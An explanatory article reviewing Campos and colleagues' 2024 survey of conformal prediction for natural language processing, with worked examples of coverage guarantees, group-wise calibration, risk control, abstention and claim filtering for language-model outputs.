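# "Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing": the 2024 survey by Campos, Farinhas, Zerva, Figueiredo and Martins

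## The survey, its argument and the method it explains

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's single answer into a set of answers. The user picks a rate in advance, say 90%, and the method builds the sets so that they contain the correct answer at least that often. It works with any model that can score candidate answers, and its usual form needs no retraining. It does need labelled examples that were not used to train the model, and those examples have to resemble the new cases in a sense defined below.

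Vladimir Vovk and co-workers introduced conformal prediction in 1999, but most computer scientists came to it late. The preprint server arXiv received 16 computer science papers containing the phrase "conformal prediction" in 2018 and 224 in 2023. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* opens with these counts and surveys the method's use in natural language processing, the field that builds translation systems, text classifiers and chatbots. Margarida Campos, António Farinhas, Chrysoula Zerva, Mário Figueiredo and André Martins posted the survey on arXiv in May 2024, and *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* published a revised version that November (volume 12, pages 1497–1516).

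Zerva, the third author, has been an assistant professor at Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon since August 2023, according to Ciência Vitae, a Portuguese register of researchers' CVs. She studies uncertainty in language systems, often using machine translation as the test case.

The survey covers only conformal methods and leaves other ways of measuring uncertainty to other surveys. It reports no experiments, so its case against the alternatives rests on the papers it cites. Some of the conformal methods it reviews are its authors' own.

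### The case for a guarantee

The argument starts with two familiar faults of language models. They hallucinate, meaning they produce fluent statements that are false. They are also poorly calibrated, so answers to which a model assigns 80% probability may be right far more or less often than 80% of the time. A user therefore can't tell from an answer alone whether it is true, and can't rely on the model's stated probability either. Campos and colleagues wrote in the preprint that "most" language systems return a single prediction without reliable confidence information, but the journal version has "some" in place of "most".

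Campos et al. identify three problems with existing methods for estimating uncertainty. Many assume that the data follow a particular distribution, many report confidence levels that do not match their error rates, and some require too much computation to run on large models. The first problem is the most fundamental. A common method trains a model to output a mean and a spread, assuming that the true values follow a bell curve around the prediction. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that when the bell curve is the wrong shape, even infinite data would not necessarily make the estimated spread reliable.

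The journal version adds a discussion section, absent from the preprint, that considers two more alternatives to conformal prediction. One is reranking, in which a system generates several candidate outputs and then picks one by voting or with a second model that scores quality. Many systems now do this. Campos and colleagues accept that it improves quality and reduces hallucinations, but object that it neither measures the remaining uncertainty nor guarantees anything. If all ten candidate translations are wrong, the reranker still returns one of them, with no sign that it is wrong.

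The other rival is tuning a model to lower its expected calibration error. Researchers compute this error by sorting predictions into bins by confidence, comparing average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps. The result depends on the choice of bins. For example, a model might assign 60% confidence to half its answers and get 80% of them right, and assign 80% confidence to the other half and get 60% right. With one bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the error is zero. With two bins, one for each half, the error is 20 percentage points. The authors add that even a low error doesn't bound any risk that a user might care about.

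Campos et al. want a system for sensitive settings, such as medicine and education, that can abstain or defer to a human when its confidence falls below a threshold that comes with a guarantee. Conformal prediction offers a guarantee without assumptions about the shape of the data. They present it as a complement to calibration methods, for cases where coverage (the probability that the prediction set contains the correct answer) matters. That seems right, because the sets are built from the model's own scores, so better probabilities tend to make better sets. In a talk for Instituto Superior Técnico's *Priberam Machine Learning Lunch Seminar*, Zerva gave another reason to use conformal prediction. Users often have no access to a model's parameters or its training, which makes it hard to find a suitable method. Conformal prediction can treat the model as a black box, provided that the model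 produces a usable score.

A lot hangs on the word "guarantee" here, so it is worth seeing exactly what the method does.

### Split conformal prediction

The commonly used version is split conformal prediction, which trains the model once and calibrates once. The original version, full conformal prediction, refits the model for every candidate answer to every new input, which is infeasible for a large language model.

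Campos and colleagues use the example of a model that reads a clinical report and assigns a disease. For a report x, the model gives each possible disease y a probability p(y|x). The user chooses an error rate α, so that the target coverage is 1 − α. Then:

1. Collect a calibration set: n reports with known diagnoses, none of which the model saw in training.
2. Give each of these reports a non-conformity score, a number that is high when an answer fits the input badly. The usual choice is s(x,y) = 1 − p(y|x), with the true diagnosis as y.
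3. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. The brackets mean "round up".
4. For a new report, score every possible disease in the same way and return all those whose score does not exceed the threshold. That is the prediction set.

The first step matters because a model usually does better on examples it has trained on than on new ones. Scores from the training data therefore tend to be too low, as does any threshold computed from them. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, warn that intervals built from training errors can "grossly undercover", meaning that they miss the true value far more often than the stated error rate.

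Now a small case with numbers. Let n = 19 and α = 0.1. Then (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score, the second largest of the nineteen. Suppose it is 0.80. A disease enters the set if 1 − p is at most 0.80, which means that its probability is at least 0.20. A new report comes in and the model spreads its probability over four diseases:

| Disease | Probability | Score | In the set? |
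|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.45 | yes |
| B | 0.25 | 0.75 | yes |
| C | 0.12 | 0.88 | no |
| D | 0.08 | 0.92 | no |

The system returns A and B. If the model had put 0.97 on A, the set would have contained only A. If it had split its probability 0.30, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.20, the set would have contained all four. The sets grow as the model's probability spreads out. A set can also be empty, which counts as a miss. With dozens of possible diseases, the model might give every one of them a probability under 0.20 for some report.

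The calibration set can be too small. With eight examples and α = 0.1, the formula sets the threshold at the ninth smallest score, but there are only eight. The convention is then to set the threshold at infinity and return every label, which is certain to include the correct one but gives the doctor no information. A 90% target needs at least 9 calibration examples, and a 99% target at least 99.

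Campos and colleagues also describe an equivalent way to run the last step. Each candidate label gets a p-value, as in a hypothesis test, equal to one plus the number of calibration scores at least as high as the label's own, all divided by n + 1. The set consists of the labels whose p-value exceeds α. In the example, B has at least two calibration scores above it, so its p-value is at least 3/20 and it stays in. C has at most one, so its p-value is at most 2/20 and it drops out. When a system must give one answer, the p-value of that answer is its "credibility", and one minus the highest p-value among the other labels is its "confidence".

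### Why the coverage holds

The guarantee requires only that the calibration examples and the new case be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same when their order changes. Independent draws from a single source meet this condition. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck also meet it, although each card changes the odds for the next, so exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. Text generated word by word breaks it, and a change in the incoming documents can too. Campos and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic for many language applications.

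Where the condition holds, the theorem in their survey reads:

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the correct answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n+1)

A short proof shows why coverage is 90% in the example. The new report's true diagnosis is not yet known, but it has a score, which makes twenty with the nineteen calibration scores. Training ended before calibration began, so the same fixed rule produces all twenty. By exchangeability, if they are ranked from smallest to largest, the new score has a 1/20 probability of taking each rank. The set misses the true diagnosis only if the new score is above the 18th smallest calibration score, which means it ranks 19th or 20th. The probability of that is 2/20, or 10%, so the set includes the true diagnosis with probability 90%.

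If the threshold is the k-th smallest of n calibration scores, coverage is k/(n+1). Since k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up, coverage is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n+1), which is about 0.1 percentage points when n = 1,000.

The formula uses n + 1 to count the new example along with the n calibration examples. With ten calibration examples, the plain 90% point is the ninth smallest score, and a new score is at or below it with probability 9/11, about 82%. The formula gives the tenth smallest score instead, which raises coverage to 10/11, about 91%.

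This counting argument does not depend on the quality of the model or the shape of the data's distribution, which is why the method is called "distribution-free".

The published theorem omits the assumption that no two scores are equal. The ranking step relies on this assumption, and so does the upper bound, though the lower bound holds even with ties. Ties can push coverage above the upper bound. For example, if a model gives each of ten labels a probability of 0.1, every score is 0.9, the threshold is 0.9, and every set contains all ten labels, so coverage is 100% whatever α is. Lei and colleagues do include a condition, stating that the upper bound holds if the scores have a continuous joint distribution. They also describe the upper bound as new in their paper, whereas Campos and colleagues credit the whole theorem to 2005 work by Vovk and co-authors.

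This slip doesn't affect the safety claim, which needs only the lower bound. But ties are not unusual in language work. Someone who can't see a model's probabilities might ask it the same question ten times and use the frequency of each answer as its score. That score can take only eleven values, so any calibration set with more than eleven examples must contain ties, and the prediction sets may be larger than necessary. Adding a tiny random amount to each score, as Angelopoulos and Bates suggest, restores the upper bound.

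### What the 90% refers to

The theorem's 90% probability is an average over all the reports that might come in and all the calibration sets that someone might have collected. Coverage can differ considerably from 90% for particular kinds of report or particular calibration sets. So the theorem doesn't imply that this patient, whose set is {A, B}, has A or B with probability 90%.

Coverage can be 90% overall but 100% on easy reports and far lower on hard ones, or on one group of patients. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved that no method can guarantee 90% coverage on each single input in a useful way. If a method did so for every possible distribution of the data, then at almost any input with no chance of recurring exactly, it would have to include each label with probability at least 90%. With ten labels, the average set there would hold at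 least nine of them. Long texts are close to that case, since the same report hardly ever appears twice. A variant of the method achieves the more modest aim of coverage within broad groups.

The averaging also matters for the proposal that systems should abstain, because the error rate can be higher among the cases they do answer. Suppose a hospital lets the system answer only when the set holds a single disease, and this happens for half the reports. The theorem limits misses to 10% of all reports, but all of those misses could be among the reports the system answers, in which case one answer in five would be wrong. The survey moves from coverage to abstention without mentioning this gap. To limit the error rate among the answers given, a hospital needs a method that bounds that rate directly.

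In practice a team collects one calibration set and keeps it, so the coverage it gets depends on which examples it happened to draw. If the draws are independent and the scores have no ties, the exact distribution of that coverage is known. Angelopoulos and Bates, who credit the result to Vovk, give it as a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1, with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n+1)α rounded down. For n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, this is Beta(901, 100), with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of just under 1 percentage point. For the nineteen examples above, it is Beta(18, 2), with the same mean and a standard deviation of 6.5 points. About 42% of calibration sets that small give coverage below 90%, and about 8% give coverage below 80%, so a particular user may get well below the "guaranteed" 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000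 examples, which typically puts coverage between 88% and 92%, and Campos and colleagues repeat the advice.

*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the standard theorem controls only the mean of this curve, while the lower tail determines how often an unfavourable calibration sample turns up. A team can guard against such samples by aiming for higher coverage. By a bound in Vovk's paper, if the team replaces α with α − √(ln(1/δ)/2n), coverage will reach 1 − α for at least a fraction 1 − δ of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration examples, a team that wants 90% coverage with 90% certainty would run the method at α = 0.066. At those settings the adjustment needs more than 115 examples, so it can't be used with nineteen.

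The coverage guarantee is not evidence that the model is good. Angelopoulos and Bates consider scores that are pure random noise. The guarantee still holds, but each set is a random sample of the labels, large enough to contain the right one 90% of the time. With ten labels, each set has about nine, which is roughly the size Vovk's result requires for 90% coverage on every single input.

A good model and a useless one both reach the coverage target, but they differ in the size of their sets. Campos and colleagues call this efficiency and measure it mainly by the average number of labels per set, which doesn't require the correct answers for the test data. They also suggest using the average p-value of the wrong labels, which should be low, when the correct answers are available. An average of two labels might mean two on every report, or one on most reports and a long list on a few. The second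 pattern is usually more helpful to a doctor, provided that the long lists fall on the hard cases. For this reason, Angelopoulos and Bates warn against simply choosing the procedure with the smallest average.

The set's size also depends on how much certainty the user wants. In the example, raising coverage from 90% to 95% moves the threshold from the 18th smallest score to the 19th, which is the largest. If that score is 0.93, the set also includes diseases C and D, so the doctor gets all four diseases.

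## Classification, tagging and the evaluation of systems

Conformal prediction has to score every possible answer, which is easy with ten labels but infeasible when the answer could be any paragraph of English. It therefore suits tasks where a system picks from a short list, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative. It also suits tasks where the system predicts a number, such as a quality score for a translation, in which case the prediction set is an interval.

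### An easy task and a hard one

Part-of-speech tagging, which marks each word as a noun, a verb and so on, is close to the ideal case. Taggers are usually right, and a doubtful word tends to have only a few plausible tags. Dey, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Conformal prediction for text infilling and part-of-speech prediction*, used the Brown Corpus, a collection of about 57,000 English sentences, with 190 possible tags. They trained a tagger built on BERT, a language model that reads the words on both sides of a gap, and set aside a tenth of the sentences for calibration and a tenth for testing. Averaged over five random splits, the results were:

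| Target coverage | Measured coverage | Sets with more than one tag | Average tags per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95.0% | 0% | 0.96 |
| 99% | 99.0% | 3.3% | 1.04 |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 35.8% | 2.63 |

Campos and colleagues quote only the middle row, reporting that "fewer than 4%" of sets have more than one answer. The tagger's single best guess was right 97.9% of the time, which is already above the 95% target, so the method meets that target by returning no tag for about 4% of words. At 99.9%, more than a third of the words get several tags.

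The coverage is also per word. If misses were independent, the 99% setting would cover every correct tag in only about 82% of twenty-word sentences. This matters because one wrong tag can spoil a later analysis of the whole sentence, as Dey and colleagues point out.

Medical exam questions are much harder. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and the Arabic-centred Jais-adapted-7B, on 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic multiple-choice questions. Coverage was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 settings. But at 90% coverage, the average prediction set contained 63% of the options for Qwen in English and 78% in Arabic, and 86% for Jais in English and 89% in Arabic. Sets chosen at random would need 90% of the options to reach the same coverage, so the Jais sets were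 almost uninformative. The English and Arabic benchmarks contain different questions, so the gap between their results may not be due to language.

Mariya also tried temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by one fitted constant to soften overconfident probabilities. It removed 82% to 93% of the calibration error but left the average set size almost unchanged. Rescaling doesn't change which option the model ranks first, and these models often ranked the wrong one first. Abstention worked better, at least for Qwen, the stronger model, in English. When Qwen answered only the fifth of questions where its top option had the largest lead, its error rate fell from 43.9% to 9.8%.

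### Credibility and confidence

Many systems must always return one label, and for these Campos and colleagues recommend using credibility and confidence. Both come from the p-values described earlier, which are high when a label fits the text well.

If a film review has p-values of 0.60 for "positive" and 0.01 for "negative", the system predicts "positive" with credibility 0.60 (the p-value of the predicted label) and confidence 0.99 (one minus the second-highest p-value). A more mixed review might have p-values of 0.30 and 0.25, giving credibility 0.30 and confidence 0.75. Low confidence means that another label is also plausible, while low credibility means that even the best label fits badly, perhaps because the text is unlike anything in the calibration set.

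Credibility is easy to misread as the chance of being right. For exchangeable data, the p-values of correct labels are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they average about one half however good the model is. In the part-of-speech experiment, the correct tags had an average p-value of 0.501, although the tagger was right 98% of the time. Dey and colleagues use "credibility" for one minus the survey's quantity, so a high value is a bad sign in their paper.

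In the survey's main sentiment example, Maltoudoglou and colleagues added a conformal predictor to a BERT classifier. When the predictor had to give a single answer for each text, it was as accurate as the original classifier and also supplied the two measures.

With only two labels, though, the usual score (one minus the model's probability) cannot flag both ambiguous and strange reviews at the same threshold. The two probabilities add up to one, so at least one label always scores 0.5 or less. A threshold of 0.5 or higher therefore rules out empty sets, which would flag strange reviews, and a lower one rules out sets with both labels, which would flag ambiguous reviews. Messoudi and co-workers, also covered in the survey, avoided this with a score based on how typical a text is of each class. Their predictor returned both labels for a noisy review and an empty set for outliers.

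### Coverage within groups

Suppose 5% of a hospital's reports describe a drug reaction. A system that covers none of those reports and 94.7% of the rest has an overall coverage of 0.95 × 94.7%, or about 90%. It meets a 90% coverage target even though it misses every case the hospital built it to find.

Mondrian conformal prediction fixes this by setting a separate threshold for each class. The threshold for "positive" comes only from calibration reports whose true label is positive, and a new report's set includes "positive" if that label's score is at or below this threshold. Coverage then reaches 90% within each class. The same method works for groups the system can identify in advance, such as patients' age bands.

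Setting a separate threshold for each class has two drawbacks. First, if the model assigns too little probability to rare positives, they get high non-conformity scores, so their threshold is lenient and the prediction sets of many negative reports also include "positive". Campos and colleagues cite a study of paraphrase detection by Giovannotti and Gammerman in which this loss of efficiency was small. Second, the method needs more labelled data. A calibration set of 1,000 reports contains only about 50 positives, so the coverage on positives has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, compared with just under 1 point for 1,000 positives. Collecting 1,000 positives would take about 20,000 labelled reports.

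Finer groups make this worse. At a 90% target, prediction sets for any group with fewer than nine calibration examples contain every label, as all sets would if each input were its own group. Vovk's impossibility result, described earlier, implies that no procedure can avoid this without further assumptions about the data.

*Sparse Activations as Conformal Predictors* (Campos, Cálem and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with the survey, starts from functions that turn a model's raw scores into probabilities. Softmax, the usual function, gives every label some probability, while sparse alternatives such as sparsemax give many labels exactly zero. The remaining labels form a set, and conformal calibration can choose the temperature that makes this set the right size.

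For sparsemax, a label's non-conformity score is the sum of the gaps between its raw score and every higher one. With raw scores of 3.0, 2.5 and 1.0, the non-conformity scores are 0, 0.5 and 2.0 + 1.5 = 3.5. If calibration gives a threshold of 2, the prediction set contains the first two labels. Dividing the raw scores by 2 and applying sparsemax gives probabilities of 0.625, 0.375 and 0, so the same two labels have nonzero probabilities.

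On 20 Newsgroups, a dataset of forum posts on twenty topics, a tuned version of this method gave smaller sets than the standard score. On the image datasets, the two performed about equally well. But the underlying BERT classifier was right on only 74% of the posts, and at 99% coverage no method produced any one-label sets. The paper also reports coverage by set size for ImageNet, a large image collection. With the standard score and a 90% target, sets with at most one label had 93.2% coverage, but those with four to six labels had only 80.8%, so the target overstates how reliable these larger sets are.

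### Does equal coverage make a system fair?

The survey proposes equalized coverage, meaning the same coverage for each population group, as a way of "correcting" biased predictions without expensive retraining. Setting a separate threshold for each group does equalize coverage. But equal coverage may not serve people in each group equally well, and an experiment has tested whether it does.

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024), Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues recruited 600 people for three labelling tasks. In the text task, participants read short biographies and chose each subject's occupation from ten options. Some worked unaided, some saw ordinary conformal sets, and some saw sets with equal coverage for men's and women's biographies.

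Ordinary prediction sets for women's and men's biographies differed in average size by 0.03 labels, and equalizing coverage between the two groups widened the difference to 0.43. Compared with unaided work, ordinary sets multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.46 for women's biographies and 1.63 for men's. Sets with equal coverage multiplied them by 1.91 and 1.44, which widened the gap between the groups' gains. In an image task, people labelled pictures of older people slightly less accurately with equal-coverage sets than with no help, but the difference was not statistically significant.

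Cresswell and colleagues attribute the unequal benefits to set size, because people do best with short sets, and they recommend equalizing set size instead of coverage. But in another arm of their text task, a non-conformal method produced sets that differed in size by only 0.01 labels between the groups, and the benefits were as unequal as under equal coverage. So the trial is good evidence against treating equal coverage as fairness, and weaker evidence for equalizing set size.

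### Comparing language models by set size

Set size can also measure how certain a model is. If two models reach the same coverage, the one with smaller sets is more certain. In *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024) turned five tasks, from exam questions to summarization, into multiple-choice questions with six options, always including "I don't know" and "None of the above". Each task had 10,000 questions, half for calibration and half for testing, and the target coverage was 90%.

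The headline finding, which the survey repeats, is that a more accurate model can be less certain. Two of the paper's four main examples look like this:

| Task | Model | Accuracy | Average set size | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense inference | Qwen-14B | 91.0% | 2.02 | 95.3% |
| Commonsense inference | Yi-6B | 76.5% | 1.88 | 92.4% |
| Summarization | InternLM-7B | 34.4% | 4.47 | 90.3% |
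| Summarization | Falcon-7B | 24.7% | 3.92 | 90.7% |

The first pair, Qwen-14B and Yi-6B, is a poor comparison because Qwen-14B's sets covered the right answer 95.3% of the time, well above the target and above Yi-6B's rate, and higher coverage usually requires more labels per set. With 5,000 calibration questions, the excess over the target is too large to be chance. Tied scores or a rule against empty sets could explain it.

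The second pair is a more reliable comparison because the coverage is nearly equal. Accuracy depends only on how often the right answer ranks first, whereas set size also depends on how low it ranks the rest of the time. InternLM-7B ranked the right summary first more often than Falcon-7B, but its sets had to extend further down the ranking to include the right summary in the other cases.

This divergence is the exception, though. Averaged over the five tasks, the eleven models in the main comparison rank almost the same by accuracy as by set size, and only InternLM-7B is clearly out of place. The survey mentions "an inverse correlation" in some cases, which fits particular pairs of models on particular tasks but is not the general pattern.

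### Intervals around translation scores

Automatic metrics give a translation a score meant to predict a human rating. Zerva and Martins, two of the survey's authors, studied metrics that compare the output with a reference translation. They used conformal prediction to turn the uncertainty estimates that existing methods attach to each score into intervals with a coverage guarantee.

One common method divides the gap between the human and automatic scores for each calibration translation by the estimated uncertainty. It then takes the usual conformal threshold of these ratios and multiplies each new uncertainty estimate by it to get the half-width of the interval. For example, a metric might give a translation 0.70 with an estimated spread of 0.05. If the errors followed a bell curve with that spread, a 90% interval would be 0.70 ± 0.08. If the calibration threshold is 3, the estimated spread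 was too small and the interval becomes 0.70 ± 0.15.

Calibration corrects average coverage, but the width of the intervals still depends on the starting method. Campos and colleagues report that coverage also varied across languages and levels of translation quality, and Zerva and Martins showed that equalized conformal prediction can address this. Grouping by language is simple because the language is known beforehand. Grouping by quality is harder because the true quality of a new translation is unknown, so a threshold for "poor translations" has to rely on the predicted score, which is itself uncertain.

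The survey also covers Giovannotti's work on scoring translations without a reference translation, which uses the most similar past examples to estimate a full probability distribution around each quality score.

### Shortlists for models and for people

A prediction set can also be an intermediate step. Choubey and co-workers (2022), whom the survey cites, worked on classification with large pretrained models, where running time grows with the number of candidate labels. A small, fast classifier first produces a conformal set, and the large model chooses only among the labels in it. Cutting fifty labels to five would save most of the running time. But if the set contains the right label 95% of the time, the final answer can be right at most 95% of the time.

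Campos and colleagues hope that people can use shortlists too, in writing aids, interactive translation and other decisions. They cite *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024), which reports a trial where 450 people received either no help, the model's top three labels, or conformal sets with about the same coverage as the top three. Participants were most accurate with conformal sets in all three tasks, but they were not consistently faster. In labelling the emotion in Reddit comments, they were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with the top three.

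The model alone, however, got 67.2% of those comments right. It also beat the assisted humans at the other text task, labelling names in Wikipedia sentences by type, and lost to them only on images. So the trial shows that conformal sets help people more than fixed lists do, but the model alone was most accurate on these two text tasks. The participants were members of the public, and experts with knowledge that the model lacks might do better.

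How much a prediction set helps depends on how people use it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) models two extremes: an expert who always recognizes the right label if it is in the set, and a guesser who picks from the set at random. With 90% coverage and two labels in every set, the expert is right 90% of the time and the guesser 45%. At the same coverage, smaller sets would help only the guesser. Real people seem to fall somewhere between the two. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), a study in which 2,751 people labelled images, smaller sets led to more accurate answers unless the images were too easy.

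Forcing people to choose from the set can do harm because some would have correctly picked a label outside it. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) reviews work on this risk and cites a method whose sets improved human accuracy more than standard conformal sets did. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the theory doesn't define how best to use a set. A doctor given a set of three diseases can't tell from it which is most likely, but could with calibrated probabilities.

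Suggestion tools avoid some of this because the user can ignore a bad suggestion. *Judgment-Grounded Expansion for Peer Review Generation* (2026), which cites the survey, uses conformal sets to offer reviewers candidate comments that expand on a judgement they have already made. A larger set is more likely to include the comment the reviewer had in mind, but it takes longer to read.

Finally, Campos and colleagues suggest that a set of labels can represent disagreement between annotators more faithfully than a single label, since readers often differ legitimately over whether one sentence implies another. They cite no experiment that tests the idea, and the coverage guarantee alone doesn't ensure that sets reflect such disagreement. If 60% of annotators choose "implies" and 40% choose "neutral", but the calibration data record only the majority vote, a set containing just "implies" counts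 as correct. Calibrating on the label of one randomly chosen annotator would count that set as a miss 40% of the time, which would at least favor including both labels. Even then, a two-label set could mean either that both readings are valid or that the model is uncertain which one is.

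## Guarantees for whole generated answers

Campos and colleagues name two obstacles to conformal text generation. The first is that free text has too many possible answers to score them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁹⁴ possible outputs of just twenty tokens. The second is that each token depends on those before it, which breaks exchangeability.

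When the outputs are numbers, a prediction set can be an interval instead of a list, but text has no useful equivalent. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, point out that one could define a distance between texts and include everything within some radius, but no one could list or describe the resulting set. A language model can generate sample answers one at a time, so most workarounds start from one or more of these answers and differ in what they guarantee about them.

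### Turning generation into a choice

One approach is to generate a few options and treat the task as a multiple-choice question. The survey cites Kumar et al. (2023) for this, although they used an exam benchmark that supplies four options per question. The prediction set has the usual guarantee of containing the right option with probability 1 − α. This guarantee covers only the choice among the options, so it does not apply if a model wrote them and they are all wrong.

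Kumar and co-workers calibrated each exam subject separately, with good reason. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, applied a single threshold to 16 subjects from the same benchmark. Overall coverage was on target, but coverage was too high for professional medicine and too low for clinical knowledge.

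Ren and co-workers (2023) used the multiple-choice approach for a robot that follows plans written by a language model. The model's next-token probabilities give each possible action a score, and calibration turns these scores into a set of actions. If the set contains exactly one action, the robot carries it out; otherwise, it asks a person for help. As long as the person picks the right action whenever the set contains it, the robot takes the right action with probability at least 1 − α.

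For a task with several steps, a coverage guarantee for each step is weaker than one for the whole plan, just as coverage per word was weaker than coverage of the whole sentence in tagging. Guaranteeing coverage of the whole task requires calibrating on whole tasks, for example by scoring each one by its worst step.

### Sampling until one answer is acceptable

An open question can have many acceptable answers, and the user may need only one. Fisch and co-workers had already relaxed the target to including at least one acceptable answer for document retrieval, where a single suitable document can be enough to check a fact. Quach and co-workers (2024) do the same for generated text. Their system samples answers one by one and adds them to a set. A rejection rule discards answers that are poor or nearly repeat an earlier one, and a stopping rule ends the sampling once the set is likely to include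 an acceptable answer.

These rules have several thresholds that affect one another, so sorting one list of scores can't set them all. Quach and co-workers use a method called learn-then-test. They draw up candidate combinations of thresholds and measure how often each one fails on the calibration set, meaning that it produces a set with no acceptable answer. For each combination, they then test the hypothesis that the true failure rate is above the limit. If the test rejects that hypothesis, after a correction for running many tests, the combination is safe to use, and they can choose the safe combination that gives the smallest sets. To limit the number of tests, they test only combinations that no other combination beats on every measure. Campos and colleagues report that the resulting sets were valid and small, but give no sizes.

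The same method can control other properties of generated text. A prompt with good average results may still produce bad outputs too often, so Zollo and co-workers (2023) select prompts using bounds on quantities such as the worst-case toxicity of a chatbot or the spread in quality of medical summaries. Schuster and co-workers (2022) use learn-then-test to speed up generation. Their model skips its remaining layers on easy tokens, with a guarantee on the quality of the whole text.

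### Conformal risk control

Coverage treats every miss alike, but some errors are worse than others. A transcript with one wrong word is better than one with fifty. Angelopoulos and co-workers (2024) developed conformal risk control to bound the expected value of a loss, which can be any number from 0 to a maximum B. The system has a setting λ, and raising λ must never increase the loss. For example, λ might control how many answers go into a set. The rule is to choose the smallest λ for which

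(n/(n+1)) × (average calibration loss) + B/(n+1) ≤ α

With n = 99, B = 1 and α = 0.1, the second term is 0.01, so the first can be at most 0.09. The calibration losses can therefore total at most 9.

The guarantee holds for much the same reason as coverage does. The new case can add at most 1 to the total loss, so the total for all 100 cases is at most 10, an average of 0.1. If λ were chosen using all 100 cases, exchangeability would give the new case an expected loss of at most 0.1. The actual λ is chosen using only 99, but the B/(n+1) term makes it at least as large as the λ from all 100, and a larger λ can't increase the loss.

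If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the rule allows 9 misses in 99. The threshold is then the 90th smallest score, as in split conformal prediction. Other losses allow partial credit. In open-domain question answering, Angelopoulos and co-workers based the loss on the word overlap between the reference and the best answer in the set. Ernez and co-workers (2023) used the word error rate in speech recognition.

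Learn-then-test bounds the risk for the calibration set a team actually has, with probability 1 − δ, whereas conformal risk control, like the coverage theorem, bounds an average over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn. Learn-then-test also doesn't need the loss to fall as λ rises. Its stronger guarantee allows fewer misses on the calibration set. With 99 independent examples and δ = 0.1, an exact binomial test of a single setting allows only 5, compared with 9 under risk control.

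### Abstaining

Yadkori and co-workers (2024) use conformal risk control to decide when a model should abstain. Campos and co-workers want systems in sensitive settings to be able to abstain. The loss is 1 when the system answers incorrectly and 0 when it answers correctly or abstains, so a stricter confidence threshold never increases the loss.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* that this limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, not of the answers given. As with the hospital system described earlier, a system that answers only a fifth of the questions could meet a 10% limit even if half of its answers were wrong.

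Standard risk control can't bound the error rate among the answers given, because that rate does not always fall as the system becomes stricter. If a system gives ten answers, one of them wrong, and a stricter setting withholds a right one, the error rate rises from 10% to about 11%. The rule above can fail arbitrarily badly for losses that can rise in this way.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, drops the requirement that the loss never rises and instead requires stability, meaning that removing one example from the data should hardly change the loss. For abstention, if removing an example moves the chosen confidence threshold by at most K places in the ranking of examples, the slack in the bound on the loss is 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K]/(n+1), where E[K] is the average of K. With α = 0.1, n = 999 and an average K of 3, the slack is 0.54 percentage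 points.

The paper adds this slack directly to the permitted error rate among the answers given, but its definition of the loss requires first dividing the slack by the share of questions answered. With this correction, a system that answers half the questions would have an error rate of at most about 11.1%, not 10.5%. Teams also have to estimate the average K by resampling their data, so the bound they compute is approximate.

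Xu and colleagues use Bayes' rule to pursue the same target. Suppose a model is right on 60% of the calibration questions. The system answers only the half on which the model is most confident, and that half includes 75% of the right answers. The share of its answers that are right is then 0.75 × 0.6/0.5, or 90%. But the derivation treats the measured 60% as the model's true accuracy. With 100 calibration questions, that figure has a standard error of about 5 points, and an error of that size would move the 90% by about 7 points, so the bound is better read as an estimate than as a guarantee. In their experiments on six datasets, the answers the system gave were right 75% of the time on average.

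### Deleting doubtful claims

A long answer is usually partly right and partly wrong, so it can make sense to remove only the doubtful parts. Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed a way to do this, called conformal factuality, in February 2024, three months before the survey. The survey doesn't discuss it, but much of the later work on guarantees for long answers builds on it.

A language model splits the answer into separate claims. Each claim gets an uncertainty score based on how well it agrees with other answers the model generates for the same prompt. The system then deletes every claim whose score is above a calibrated cut-off. With probability at least 1 − α, all the remaining claims are true.

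Suppose an answer in the calibration set has four claims with scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and the third is false. Any cut-off below 0.4 would leave only true claims, so the answer gets the value 0.4. With 99 such answers and an 80% target, the cut-off is the 20th smallest of these values. It therefore depends on the answers whose false claims look most trustworthy, and it can be so low that most true claims are removed too. Deleting everything also satisfies the guarantee, because an empty answer contains no false claims. The amount of text left therefore matters here in the way that set size matters in other uses of conformal prediction.

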